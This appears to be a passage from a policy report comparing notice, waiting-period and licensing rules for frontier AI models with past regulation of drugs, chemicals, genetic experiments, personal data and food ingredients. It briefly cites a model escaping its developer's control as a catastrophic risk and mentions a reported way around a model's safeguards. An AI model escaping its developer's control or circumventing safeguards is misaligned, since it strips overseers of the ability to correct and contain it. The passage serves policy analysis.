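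A wait before internal use would cover more, but lawmakers would have to decide whether testing counts as use. If it does, the company can't produce the results that officials need for their review, and if it doesn't, dangerous tests can take place before the wait begins. Drug law requires a company to file an application before testing a compound on people, but not before testing it on animals. The equivalent for AI might be to start the wait when a model can first affect anything outside a closed test environment. That rule would depend on how well the environment is closed off, which officials could inspect as part of a short review before training.

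The strongest case is for a short wait before training, limited to security and test arrangements, and a longer one before internal use. In Larkmoor's calendar, the longer wait ends on day 89, so it also covers the release. A further check before release would make most sense for a developer that plans to publish its weights, since it can't take them back. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers the same three stages. Its emergency orders could apply to development, internal use and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

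### AI proposals with a clock

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has sponsored the clearest American proposals for early access. One, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would give a new AI Safety Board access to a frontier model 45 days before release. On 29 September 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). One senator's objection is little evidence of how a majority would have voted.

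The 45 days are longer than the 30-day access window in the White House's voluntary framework, but they would be too short for Larkmoor's case. Access would start on day 45 and the review would end on day 90, leaving no time for an order. The board would need a faster review, or someone would need the power to hold the model back immediately.

Another Warner bill, from July 2026, sets a shorter period and requires more of developers. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises it as requiring them to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A developer that fails to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. Having the weights would let officials run their own tests, which might speed up the review, but they would still have only three weeks to finish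 it and issue any order. The minimum fine might not deter a large company, since it is only about 7 per cent of a day's revenue for one that takes in $500 million a year. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) adds that the bill would make government testing mandatory but leave incident reporting voluntary, whereas the state laws require incident reports but no government tests.

The July bill's definition of a frontier model also affects timing. The text from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A developer may not know that its model qualifies until after testing, perhaps less than 21 days before the planned release. A compute threshold would avoid this problem.

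In September, Senate negotiators were also discussing a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

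OpenAI published its own proposal in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines what it would take to make the proposal work. Under the proposal, the most capable models would have to undergo a government evaluation before release, once the federal testing centre, then called CAISI, had enough expertise and staff. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if the centre missed it, for example because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

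This is close to notice with a waiting period, except that the wait ends whether or not anyone has looked at the model. Khan points out that the rule would bind developers least when the centre was most overloaded. She suggests that a missed deadline could instead trigger a time-limited extension. She accepts that denying the government a veto serves a legitimate purpose, which is to avoid putting a single official censor between a company and its product. She finds publicity and later liability workable for most risks. They are weakest for catastrophic risks, since neither undoes a catastrophe.

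*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the centrist Washington think tank Third Way, argues that a model that fails a mandatory review should not reach the public. Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible, but gives no number of days and does not say what should happen if the reviewer is late. The scheme would be tacit approval if the model could be released once the time expired, and a licence if it had to be held back.

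Sexton also wants the rules to be predictable. In June 2026 the government used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. He objects that the government did not base the order on a systematic evaluation and later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. The episode suggests that officials can issue an order quickly when they already have the legal power, and that a published timetable would also protect companies.

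One of his two routes would give the review to private auditors licensed by the government and paid by the developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, such an auditor would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then issue an order. Sexton worries less about this delay than about nobody having to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

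Anthropic's draft bill, which it has shared with members of Congress, would make orders to halt a model harder to obtain. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. All other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend the model. The merger agencies also have to go to court, but the merging companies must wait while government lawyers prepare the case. A waiting period is therefore more important when the government needs a judge's order than when an official can act by telephone.

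### Delay, thin staff and models that keep changing

The most common objection to a waiting period is that it slows useful products and helps foreign rivals who don't have to wait. Sexton, who supports vetting, concedes that frontier models appear every few months while an agency such as the FDA can take years to approve a product. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia.

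A fixed wait is less of a burden than those examples suggest, because it can overlap with work the company would do anyway. Larkmoor tests its model for weeks before releasing it, so a 75-day wait from day 14 doesn't delay the release. It does delay internal use by 29 days, which could matter a great deal if Larkmoor relies on each model to help build the next. Officials could reduce the burden by ending the wait as soon as they are satisfied, as merger and drug regulators are allowed to do. Sexton's proposal would also let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model first, so they could prepare before everyone else had it.

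Merger notification keeps the burden low because about 98 per cent of filings need no second request. AI regulators may not be able to sort cases so easily. Khan counts only about five frontier laboratories, so there would be few filings and each might deserve a close look. The 30-day screen that suits most mergers could be too short for many AI filings.

Merger and drug reviewers also have long experience and established methods, such as market-share calculations and toxicology tests. Khan notes that AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or a system's ability to improve itself. A waiting period gives them time, but they may not know which tests to run. Under OpenAI's proposal, the centre would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, which Khan sees as a way for industry to shape the standard.

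A shortage of staff also lengthens the queue. Suppose an agency has two teams, and each needs 45 days to review a model. If filings arrived at even intervals, the teams could handle sixteen models a year. If five developers file on the same day, two reviews finish on day 45, two more on day 90 and the last on day 135. The outcome depends on what the law says about a missed deadline:

| Rule if the agency is late | Models released without a completed review | Longest wait |
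|---|---|---|
| The developer may release after 45 days | Three | 45 days |
| One extension of 45 days, then the developer may release | One | 90 days |
| No release until the agency decides | None | 135 days |

Under the most permissive rule, a developer that expects a critical review has a reason to file when the agency is busiest. The strictest rule puts the burden of the agency's staff shortage on developers, which gives them a reason to lobby for a bigger agency or for abolishing the rule. The extension divides that burden between developers and the agency, but it can't replace hiring. Sexton puts the American centre's budget at $15 million, more than the $10 million the Associated Press gave, and calls for at least $100 million. A House draft would provide about that much. Khan thinks the main constraint would then be expert staff, whom companies can pay far more. She suggests that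 with so few laboratories, government employees could do the reviews faster than a new industry of private auditors could.

A merger happens on one day, but developers keep changing a model after its main training run by adjusting it, giving it new tools and replacing it with updated versions. A 75-day wait for every update would be unworkable, and could keep a dangerous version in use while officials reviewed its fix. A wait that applied only to the original model would soon be meaningless, because the model in use would have changed.

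In drug trials, the 30-day wait applies only when the company first files. It can later add a new trial plan without another 30-day wait, as long as it has sent the plan to the FDA and an ethics board has approved it. If participants are in immediate danger, the company may change the trial first and report the change afterwards. The FDA can impose a hold at any time, so it can still act after the wait ends. An AI law could similarly combine one long wait with quick notices of updates, an exception for urgent repairs and a power to order a halt at any time.

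Some updates would be large enough to need a new waiting period. OpenAI proposes clear thresholds for re-evaluation, but developers could evade them if legislators drafted them carelessly. If the law required a new review when a developer increased training compute by 25 per cent over the previous version, five updates of 24 per cent each would almost triple the compute without triggering a review. Measuring from the last version that officials reviewed would close that gap, although it would still miss improvements from better methods.

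### Legal limits in the United States

A power to refuse a release would face legal challenges in the United States. Requiring notice raises fewer difficulties because it doesn't forbid anything. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how courts might treat approval before release, starting with the First Amendment. They think it probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. In their view, it probably also protects what people produce with a model, as the users' own speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these points, so they advise legislators to assume strong protection.

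On that assumption, requiring permission to release a model would be a prior restraint, a rule that restricts speech before it occurs. Courts almost always reject outright bans on publication. They are more tolerant of permit schemes, provided that the scheme has:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- prompt decisions
- a right to challenge the decision in court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

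The requirement of a prompt decision favours a fixed deadline over an open-ended licence. It also makes Khan's time-limited extension safer in court than a rule that keeps a model off the market until an understaffed agency decides. The burden of proof matters even more for licensing, because a licence normally puts that burden on the applicant. If the government has to justify each refusal, an American licence for AI models would be closer to tacit approval, whatever the statute called it.

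These safeguards may not be necessary if a court decides that the rule is content-neutral, meaning it doesn't depend on what the speech says. Mark and Scher expect that some tests won't count as content-neutral, because checking whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon requires looking at its text. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think this is difficult but possible, citing a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. They think a court would accept the risk of biological weapons as a justification more readily than an abstract risk of losing control of AI.

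Administrative law may be the greater obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A federal agency that received notices under a reporting law therefore could not safely reinterpret that law to add a waiting period or a veto. Mark and Scher think it could not safely rely on the Defense Production Act, the basis of the 2023 reporting duty, either.

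This weakens one argument that notification leads to licensing, which is that officials will gradually turn a reporting system into a system of control. Federal officials would have to return to Congress for each major new power. They might have gained evidence and allies, but they would still face the usual hearings, votes and objections. These rulings concern federal agencies, so state law would set the limits on the powers of New York's office.

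Congress would also have to decide how much detail to leave to the agency. A significant federal rule can go through up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 days of final review. Together these steps can take 210 to 240 days, or 360 if a complex rule needs 180 days of comment, not counting drafting. If an agency set its tests this way, developers could replace the models a rule was written for before the agency finished it. Mark and Scher note that Congress can exempt an agency from parts of the process, and that courts sometimes accept emergencies as grounds for skipping public comment. Congress could also write the waiting period, the deadline and the consequence of missing it into the statute, and let the agency update only the tests.

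## Laws on drugs, chemicals and genetic work that moved from notice to approval

Federal officials in the United States would need new legislation to turn AI notification into a power to refuse approval. Legislators have granted such powers before. American laws on new drugs and new chemicals, and British rules on genetic experiments, started with some form of notice and now require approval, at least for the riskier work. People who expect AI notification to lead to licensing can cite all three.

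### How far chosen cases can carry the argument

People remember these cases because approval followed. Few writers collect examples of reporting duties that have stayed the same for fifty years, because they are less interesting. Suppose 100 activities are subject to a notification law and 100 similar ones are not, and legislators later require licences for ten in each group. Notification made no difference, but a researcher who looks only for licences that followed notification will find ten cases that seem to show it did.

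A complete list of cases would help, but it could not show what would have happened without the notice stage. Congress might have demanded approval for drugs in 1962 regardless of what it enacted in 1938. The cases are better evidence of what triggered the change to approval and whether the agency's staff and files shaped the new law.

All three cases favor the view that notification leads to licensing, so if they lack something that view needs, the gap is stronger evidence against it. To apply to AI, the view needs examples of laws that began as California's and New York's did, by requiring information while giving officials no power to delay or object.

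### New drugs in the United States

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The product killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. No law had required the company to test it. The FDA could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

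A bill to replace the food and drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, calls the struggle over it "a campaign of attrition". He thinks there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and that the bill's supporters were fighting to keep the parts they thought essential. The deaths led Congress to add a rule on new drugs. The Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, had asked for licensing, but Congress chose tacit approval. A company had to send in its safety tests, and its application took effect on the sixtieth day unless officials stepped in. They could postpone that date to the 180th day, or refuse the application after a hearing.

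From the beginning, the American drug system had a waiting period, required companies to supply evidence and gave officials the power to refuse, so it never had an information-only stage. Its history gives some support to the view that a weaker law can take the place of a licence, since officials asked for licensing in 1937 and did not get it for a quarter of a century.

More than 9,000 applications took effect under this rule. In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. She thought the safety evidence was thin, but she had only sixty days, and a formal refusal required proof she didn't yet have.

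Kelsey used the paperwork rules instead. The FDA did not count an incomplete application as filed, so a letter listing the missing information stopped the sixty-day review period, and a new one began when the company resubmitted. She sent the first such letter in November, just before the application would have taken effect. Merrell answered, she found more gaps, and this went on for over a year. During that time she read a doctor's report in a British journal that patients taking the drug had suffered nerve damage, and she asked Merrell to show that it was safe in pregnancy.

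In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected some 10,000 children worldwide. Merrell withdrew its American application the following March. Kelsey had made a system of tacit approval work like a licence only because she kept writing letters on time. If the reviewer had been on leave, like the analyst in the Larkmoor example, the same rule would have allowed the drug onto the market.

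The law also let a company give doctors an unapproved drug for "investigational" use without telling the FDA. Merrell had sent more than two million tablets to over a thousand doctors, and some American women took them while pregnant. Congress closed this gap in 1962 by putting human trials under FDA supervision, which led to the trial rule described earlier.

The thalidomide disaster gave legislators a reason to adopt changes that Senator Estes Kefauver had already prepared. Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and by June 1962 other senators had cut much of his bill. In July the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story, and by October Congress had passed a far stronger version. It ended the automatic start, so a company had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug. It also added "and effectiveness" after "safety" in the definition of a new drug,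 although the thalidomide scandal was about safety.

Kelsey's correspondence in the FDA's files gave reporters a heroine and showed how narrowly the old rule had worked. The older applications gave the agency a list of products to check again. A transitional clause turned every application that was "effective" before the new law into an "approved" one, but this did not protect the drugs permanently. In a 1973 case about products containing citrus bioflavonoid, the US Supreme Court recounted how the FDA had withdrawn the maker's applications after it submitted no well-controlled studies of whether the products worked. The new law exempted some older drugs, but only those that no effective application had covered, so companies that had complied with the 1938 law by filing applications could be subject to the 1962 one.

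The current statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New drugs*, still uses the older word "effective". Under it, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines unless "an approval of an application" is "effective".

### New chemicals in the United States

Before 1976 a company could make a new industrial chemical without telling any federal agency. The Toxic Substances Control Act, passed that year, required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before manufacture, and the EPA could extend the period to 180 days. If the agency did nothing in that time, production could start.

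The EPA could object to a chemical, but doing so was difficult. It had to find that it lacked the data to judge the chemical, and either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people would be exposed to large amounts of it. It could then propose an order restricting or banning the chemical until the company supplied the data. If the company objected to the order, the EPA had to ask a court for an injunction. The scheme was stronger than a simple waiting period but weaker than tacit approval.

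In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the EPA had reviewed about 32,000 new chemicals since 1979 and had taken some action to reduce the risks of roughly 3,500, or 11 per cent. The 3,500 include chemicals that companies withdrew, often after officials raised concerns. About 85 per cent of the notices contained no health or safety test data, so EPA scientists usually estimated a chemical's dangers by comparing it with similar known chemicals.

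The Act did not require companies to run tests before filing. The EPA needed grounds for concern about a chemical to demand tests, and without tests it often had few. The agency later said that before 2016 it had made a formal safety finding on only about a fifth of new chemicals, and that the rest had entered commerce by default.

The change took forty years, and no single event like thalidomide triggered it. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, which convinced many people that the Act was too weak even for a notorious substance. In 2007 the European Union began requiring companies to supply safety data as a condition of selling chemicals. Several American states passed their own restrictions, and in 2009 the auditors added the EPA's chemicals programme to their list of high-risk government activities. By then the manufacturers also wanted reform,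 partly to regain public trust and partly to avoid different rules in each state.

Companies' interest in a single set of rules shaped the compromise, and state laws were among the reasons they negotiated. The amending law of June 2016 gave the EPA more power over chemicals and limited what states could do once the agency had acted. Congress accepted this preemption as part of the compromise that produced a stronger federal law.

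Since 2016, the EPA has had to reach a finding on every new chemical before anyone may make it. If it finds that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, production can begin. If it finds a possible risk, or has too little information to judge, it must issue an order with restrictions. If the agency misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting for the finding.

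| | Before June 2016 | After June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| If the EPA says nothing | Production may start when the review period ends | Production may not start |
| Chemicals on which the EPA makes a formal finding | About one in five | All |
| Time | Usually 90 days when the EPA raised no concern | 90 days in law; the auditors found that it met this in fewer than one case in ten between 2017 and 2022 |

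The share of new chemicals under restriction after 2016 has changed with EPA policy, so no single figure is comparable with the earlier 11 per cent. At first the agency issued orders for most new chemicals. From 2018 it more often cleared a chemical for the company's planned use and addressed other possible uses in a separate rule. In 2021 it returned to relying on orders.

The staff who handled notices already knew the companies and the methods, so they began applying the new test on the day the law took effect, including to notices already under review. But Congress had also given their office much more work, and by January 2017 it had more than 600 cases waiting, about twice the usual number. A shortage of reviewers now delayed chemical makers, whereas before the change it had meant that chemicals went on sale unexamined.

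The same statute also has an information-only duty, which requires a company to tell the EPA immediately if it learns that one of its chemicals presents a substantial risk. This duty dates from 1976 and remained a duty to report after the 2016 amendments, while the notice that came with a waiting period became a system of approval. The comparison is imperfect because the reporting duty mostly concerns chemicals already in use, for which a ban or restriction is a more natural next step than approval. Still, the same agency administered both duties over the same forty years.

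### Genetic manipulation in Britain

British rules on genetic work come closest to the path that people expect for AI. In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes between species, and in 1974 some called for a halt to certain experiments until they understood the dangers. A British working party then proposed a voluntary code under which laboratories would do such work only with the knowledge and agreement of a central advisory group. It also wanted the law to require notice. In August 1976 the education secretary, Fred Mulley, accepted the working party's general principles. According to his statement in Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, the working party thought this arrangement would let the government consider specific statutory control "later in the light of experience".

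The new Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group received voluntary notice of 100 experiments from 27 centres in the following year, according to The Press' *New rules for genetic biologists* (1978). In 1978 the Labour MP Leo Abse asked about companies' reluctance to notify the group, and the education secretary, Shirley Williams, replied that the group had held talks with six drug and chemical firms.

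From 1 August 1978, regulations required anyone planning genetic manipulation experiments to notify both the advisory group and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. Abse asked why the rules were "confined to notification". The employment minister, John Grant, replied that existing safety law already protected workers and the public, and that the HSE would keep the need for more regulations under review (Hansard, *Genetic manipulation*). When Abse asked about licensing laboratories, Williams called it "premature" until the government had some experience of the notification rules (Hansard, *Genetic engineering and manipulation*). She said the advisory group would recommend licensing if and when it thought this appropriate.

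Neither minister mentioned a waiting period or a power to refuse, so the duty to notify looks like information-only notification. But Williams also said that the HSE would have to make sure that laboratories had sought the group's advice and followed it. Taylor, the secretary of the committee that later replaced the group, explains in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* that HSE inspectors used the group's guidance as the standard for judging whether a laboratory was meeting its general duty to work safely. The HSE could prosecute a laboratory that wasn't. A scientist who filed a notice but ignored the advice therefore took a legal risk that a developer in New York would not.

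The definition of the regulated work soon caused trouble, much as the meaning of "serious incident" has under the EU AI Act. The regulations covered new combinations of genetic material in organisms "in which they do not naturally occur". In 1979 biologists disputed whether "they" meant the combinations or the inserted molecules. According to *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material* (Heinemann, Clark and colleagues, 2023), the answer decided whether the rules covered experiments that put a bacterium's own genes back into the same species. A few months later the authorities confirmed that the rules did cover these experiments.

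For the next decade, the case fits the idea that notification takes the place of licensing. When an MP asked in 1981 whether the law ensured proper containment, a minister answered that the existing Act and the 1978 regulations did so "so far as possible", according to Hansard's *Genetic engineering experiments*. In 1984 the government abolished the advisory group, which had never brought about a licensing system. The reason given in Hansard's *Genetic manipulation advisory group* was that most experts now thought the physical hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared". The HSE's parent commission set up a new advisory committee.

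The rules tightened anyway in 1989, without an accident. Taylor gives several reasons. The old definition was out of date, lawyers had found technical defects, and there was concern about public confidence. The 1978 regulations also covered only the making of modified organisms, so the HSE had relied on voluntary notice for their later use in factories or release into fields. The new regulations introduced a wait of 30 days before riskier laboratory work and 90 days before a release, but let laboratories report low-risk experiments once a year, after the event.

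Stewart wrote in *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering* that the proposal behind these rules would make scientists "seek permission", but the requirements she described were only notices and annual lists. If a science journalist could confuse notification with permission, the public could easily do the same with New York's register.

Consent arrived with *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 1992* (1992). They used three of the instruments defined earlier, according to risk, and added a stop order:

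- A laboratory needed the HSE's consent before its first work with the riskier group of micro-organisms, and again before each larger-scale or industrial operation with them.
- Most other work could begin after 60 days, or 90 days at new premises, unless the HSE had objected in writing.
- Small-scale work with the safest organisms needed only a yearly report once the premises were on record.
- If new information showed a significant risk, the HSE could suspend or end any work it had been told about.

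If the HSE asked for more information, the notice period stopped and the work could not begin until the HSE approved it. The British rules gave every reviewer this power, which Kelsey had improvised in 1960.

| Year | Duty for work in laboratories and factories | If officials say nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Voluntary notice to the advisory group, and its agreement | No law stops the work |
| 1978 | Compulsory notice before experiments | The work may start |
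| 1989 | 30 days' notice for riskier work; annual list for the rest | The work may start when the period ends |
| 1992 | Consent for the riskiest work; 60 or 90 days' notice for most other work | The riskiest work may not start; other work may start when the period ends |
| 2014 | Written consent for the two highest of four risk classes; 45 days' wait before a laboratory's first work in the second class | The same |

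*The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* also let some work go ahead on notice alone. A laboratory that has already done class 2 work can start a new class 2 project as soon as the HSE acknowledges its notice, which it must do within ten working days. For the lowest class, the laboratory has to notify only the premises. Britain ended up requiring a licence for the riskiest work, but less paperwork for the least risky work than it had in 1978.

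Britain's immediate reason for requiring consent was European law. In 1990 the European Community adopted two directives on genetically modified organisms, one for contained work and one for releases, which member states had to put into national law. The directives bound all twelve member states, whether or not they had a notification law, so Britain would have had to require consent even if it had never passed the 1978 regulations.

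The British system may still have influenced the directives. Taylor writes that Britain had some ten years' experience of such a scheme before any other member state had a law on the subject. An HSE specialist chaired the international expert group whose 1986 report shaped the directive on contained work. Taylor helped to run the system he praises, so he is not a neutral judge of its influence. The British contribution he describes most clearly is the lighter treatment of low-risk work, and there is little sign that officials' files persuaded anyone to require consent for the rest. He reports that European industry lobbyists feared the directive on releases would be "little more than a disguised moratorium".

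### The missing information-only start

None of the three is a clear case of information-only notification turning into licensing. From the start, the two American laws imposed a wait and gave officials some way to object. Britain began closer to information-only notification, but inspectors enforced an advisory group's guidance, and a European directive brought in the consent requirement. Other fields may contain a clearer example. A fair search would list notification laws first and then check what became of each.

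So the history better supports a narrower claim, that a waiting period with a power to object can become a licence. Such a rule makes an agency form a view of each file by a fixed date. When the rule fails, legislators can understand what went wrong, such as a drug that almost reached the market because time was running out, or thousands of chemicals that nobody had formally judged. With information-only notices, the worst that can emerge is that officials knew of a danger and had no power to act. That might be an even stronger argument for a licence, but none of these cases tested it.

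Britain also had a legal advantage that AI regulators mostly lack. Ministers made the 1978, 1989 and 1992 rules as regulations under existing Acts, so for work in containment they could move from notice to a waiting period, and then to consent, without a new statute. New York's AI office can also write rules, but its Act points towards more reporting, and a federal agency would need new authority from Congress.

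Britain took 14 years to move from its first statutory notice requirement for genetic work to a consent requirement. The United States took 24 years for drugs and 40 for chemicals. The European duty to notify the Commission about frontier models has applied only since August 2025, so the lack of a licensing requirement so far is not yet evidence that notification either leads to licensing or replaces it.

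## Laws that replaced approval with notice, or dropped notice altogether

Drug, chemical and genetic laws moved from some form of notice to approval, but legislators and agencies have also moved the other way. Sweden once required a permit for computer files of personal data, then replaced most permits with notices, and the European Union later abolished the notices. American food regulators gave up a slow procedure for endorsing ingredients and invited companies to send notices instead. American biologists once needed approval for certain experiments and can now start them if they notify a local committee the same day. People who argue for starting with notices assume that a licence is hard to undo, and these cases test that assumption.

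Relaxing a rule is justified if people have learned that the activity is less dangerous than they feared, or that the rule did little to reduce the danger. It is erosion if the danger is as great or as uncertain as before, and the rule was relaxed because officials could not keep up or companies wanted it gone.

### Personal data in Europe

Sweden passed the first national data protection law, the Data Act, in 1973. Anyone who wanted to keep a computer file on people needed permission from a new agency, the Data Inspection Board. The Board could also set conditions, for example on security, how long the keeper held the data and whether it had to tell the people in the file. Computers were expensive then and belonged mostly to governments and large companies, so a small agency could hope to examine each file.

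In 1982 the Swedish parliament kept the permit requirement for sensitive files, such as records of crime or illness, and let most other file keepers register and pay a fee instead. By the 1990s people had computers at home, and the law still formally applied to those too. Palme (1998), a Swedish computer scientist, argued that full enforcement would make almost the whole Swedish part of the internet illegal, and that leaving a law unenforced invites corruption. He wanted the law to cover only real databases about people. There were now far too many files to license, though nobody had shown that they were less dangerous than in 1973.

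The replacement came from Article 18 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which made organisations notify a supervisory authority before they began processing personal data by computer. The notice included the organisation's name, its purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients, any transfers outside the EU and a general description of security. The directive set no waiting period for ordinary processing, but Article 20 required a check before operations likely to pose specific risks could begin.

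Sweden's *Personal Data Act* (1998) replaced the old law. Mondaq's *Data Protection Laws of the World Handbook* describes wide exemptions from the Act's notification duty. A company did not have to notify if it had appointed a data protection officer and told the Board. The government or the Board could also exempt processing that was unlikely to intrude on people's privacy, such as files on a company's own customers and employees.

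Britain's data protection register listed roughly 400,000 organisations by the mid-2010s. Reading each entry once for ten minutes would have taken about forty people a year, and ten minutes is too short to learn whether an organisation handles its data well. A dental practice, for instance, would report that it kept records on patients and staff, which the regulator could have assumed without a notice.

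In 2012, the European Commission proposed ending the general duty to notify, which it estimated cost businesses €130 million a year. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, abolished the duty. GDPR.eu's *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement* gives the legislators' reasons. They wrote that general notification was a burden and "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". They wanted procedures that focus on processing likely to pose a high risk.

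Suppose a supermarket chain plans to identify shoppers by their faces. Under the GDPR, it must first write an impact assessment describing the system, why the chain needs it, the risks to shoppers and the safeguards. If the chain concludes that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The authority has eight weeks to reply, or fourteen in a complex case, and can suspend the deadline while it waits for information. It may give written advice or use its other powers, which include banning the processing. If it doesn't reply in time, it can still intervene later.

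The chain judges whether a high risk remains, so it largely decides whether the authority hears of the plan. A company that dislikes scrutiny has a reason to rate its safeguards highly. But the authority can demand the assessment at any time, and a company that fails to write a required assessment or to consult when it should can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies must also report data breaches that put people at risk, which the 1995 directive did not require, and must do so within 72 hours where feasible.

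Cost and overload explain this change better than any evidence that data processing had become safe. The notices showed only that they were of limited use. Legislators dropped them and strengthened the enforcement powers behind them in the same regulation, so the relaxation looks justified if companies assess themselves honestly. The case also counts against the view that notification leads to licensing, because two decades of compulsory notices never led to a general permit requirement.

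AI registers are unlikely to overwhelm officials in this way soon, because so few companies train frontier models, but a fixed compute threshold would eventually fill the registers with models that no longer worry anyone. A register may also outlast its usefulness because its fees fund the regulator. Registration fees paid for the British regulator's data protection work, so the government replaced them with a separate charge when the notices ended. New York's AI office will similarly depend on payments from the companies on its register.

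### Food ingredients in the United States

Since 1958 American law has required FDA approval for new food additives, except substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). The exemption was meant for common ingredients such as flour and vinegar, but it has become one of the main routes by which new ingredients enter the food supply (National Agricultural Law Center, 2026). A company may decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies and sell it without telling anyone.

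From 1972, companies could petition the FDA to endorse a substance. The agency announced the petition, asked for public comments, reviewed the substance's safety and published a regulation. The petition was voluntary, so it was never a licence. By the late 1980s it had in practice become a notice. The backlog was so long that companies often began selling once the FDA had accepted a petition for filing, and the agency typically took no further action, according to Food Safety Magazine.

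In 1997 the FDA proposed to make this official. A company would send a notice with its evidence, and the agency would reply by letter, usually saying it had no questions. FDA officials said the change would free resources for food additive questions involving public health. The agency ran the scheme on an interim basis for nineteen years and completed the rule in August 2016, after the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, sued and obtained a consent decree, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Rule Formalizes Voluntary GRAS Notification System for Substances Added to Food* (2016). In the FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016), officials added that the slow petition process had discouraged companies from taking part.

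*FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined the scheme's first eleven years. Companies sent 274 notices, about 25 a year. The FDA had no questions about 211 of them, found the evidence insufficient in 16 and stopped reviewing 41 at the company's request, with six still pending. A company could sell its ingredient even after an unfavourable letter. Excluding pending cases, the agency met its 180-day target for 79 per cent of notices sent from 1998 to 2004, but only 44 per cent of those sent from 2005 to 2008.

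The auditors were more concerned about what the agency did not learn:

- Officials could not estimate how many ingredients companies had cleared without telling them. One international food company said it made about five such decisions a year. Ten companies like it would make fifty, twice the number of notices.
- The FDA did not ask whether the experts who vouched for an ingredient were independent. Some companies used their own staff.
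- It did not know whether companies reconsidered an ingredient when new research appeared.
- If people fell ill, investigators would struggle to trace the cause to an ingredient that nobody had reported.

In 1997 the FDA had also announced random audits of the companies' evidence, but it never carried them out.

FDA officials told the auditors that the unreported ingredients did not worry them much, because GRAS substances generally pose a low risk. The best available check only partly supports this view. Between about 1972 and 1982, a committee of outside scientists reviewed 422 GRAS substances for the agency and questioned the safety of 35, or 8 per cent. For 30 of these, it wanted safety evidence it had not seen. By December 2009 the FDA had confirmed 17 of the 35 as GRAS and had issued no regulation on the other 18.

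Companies could already skip the petition before 1997, so the new scheme removed no legal protection, and its simplicity may have attracted companies that would otherwise have told the FDA nothing. Oversight weakened because an exemption grew far beyond flour and vinegar while the agency lacked the staff to keep track of it. The notices did not supply the evidence for the change, since the FDA had chosen the scheme before it received any, and a company with a doubtful ingredient could avoid sending one.

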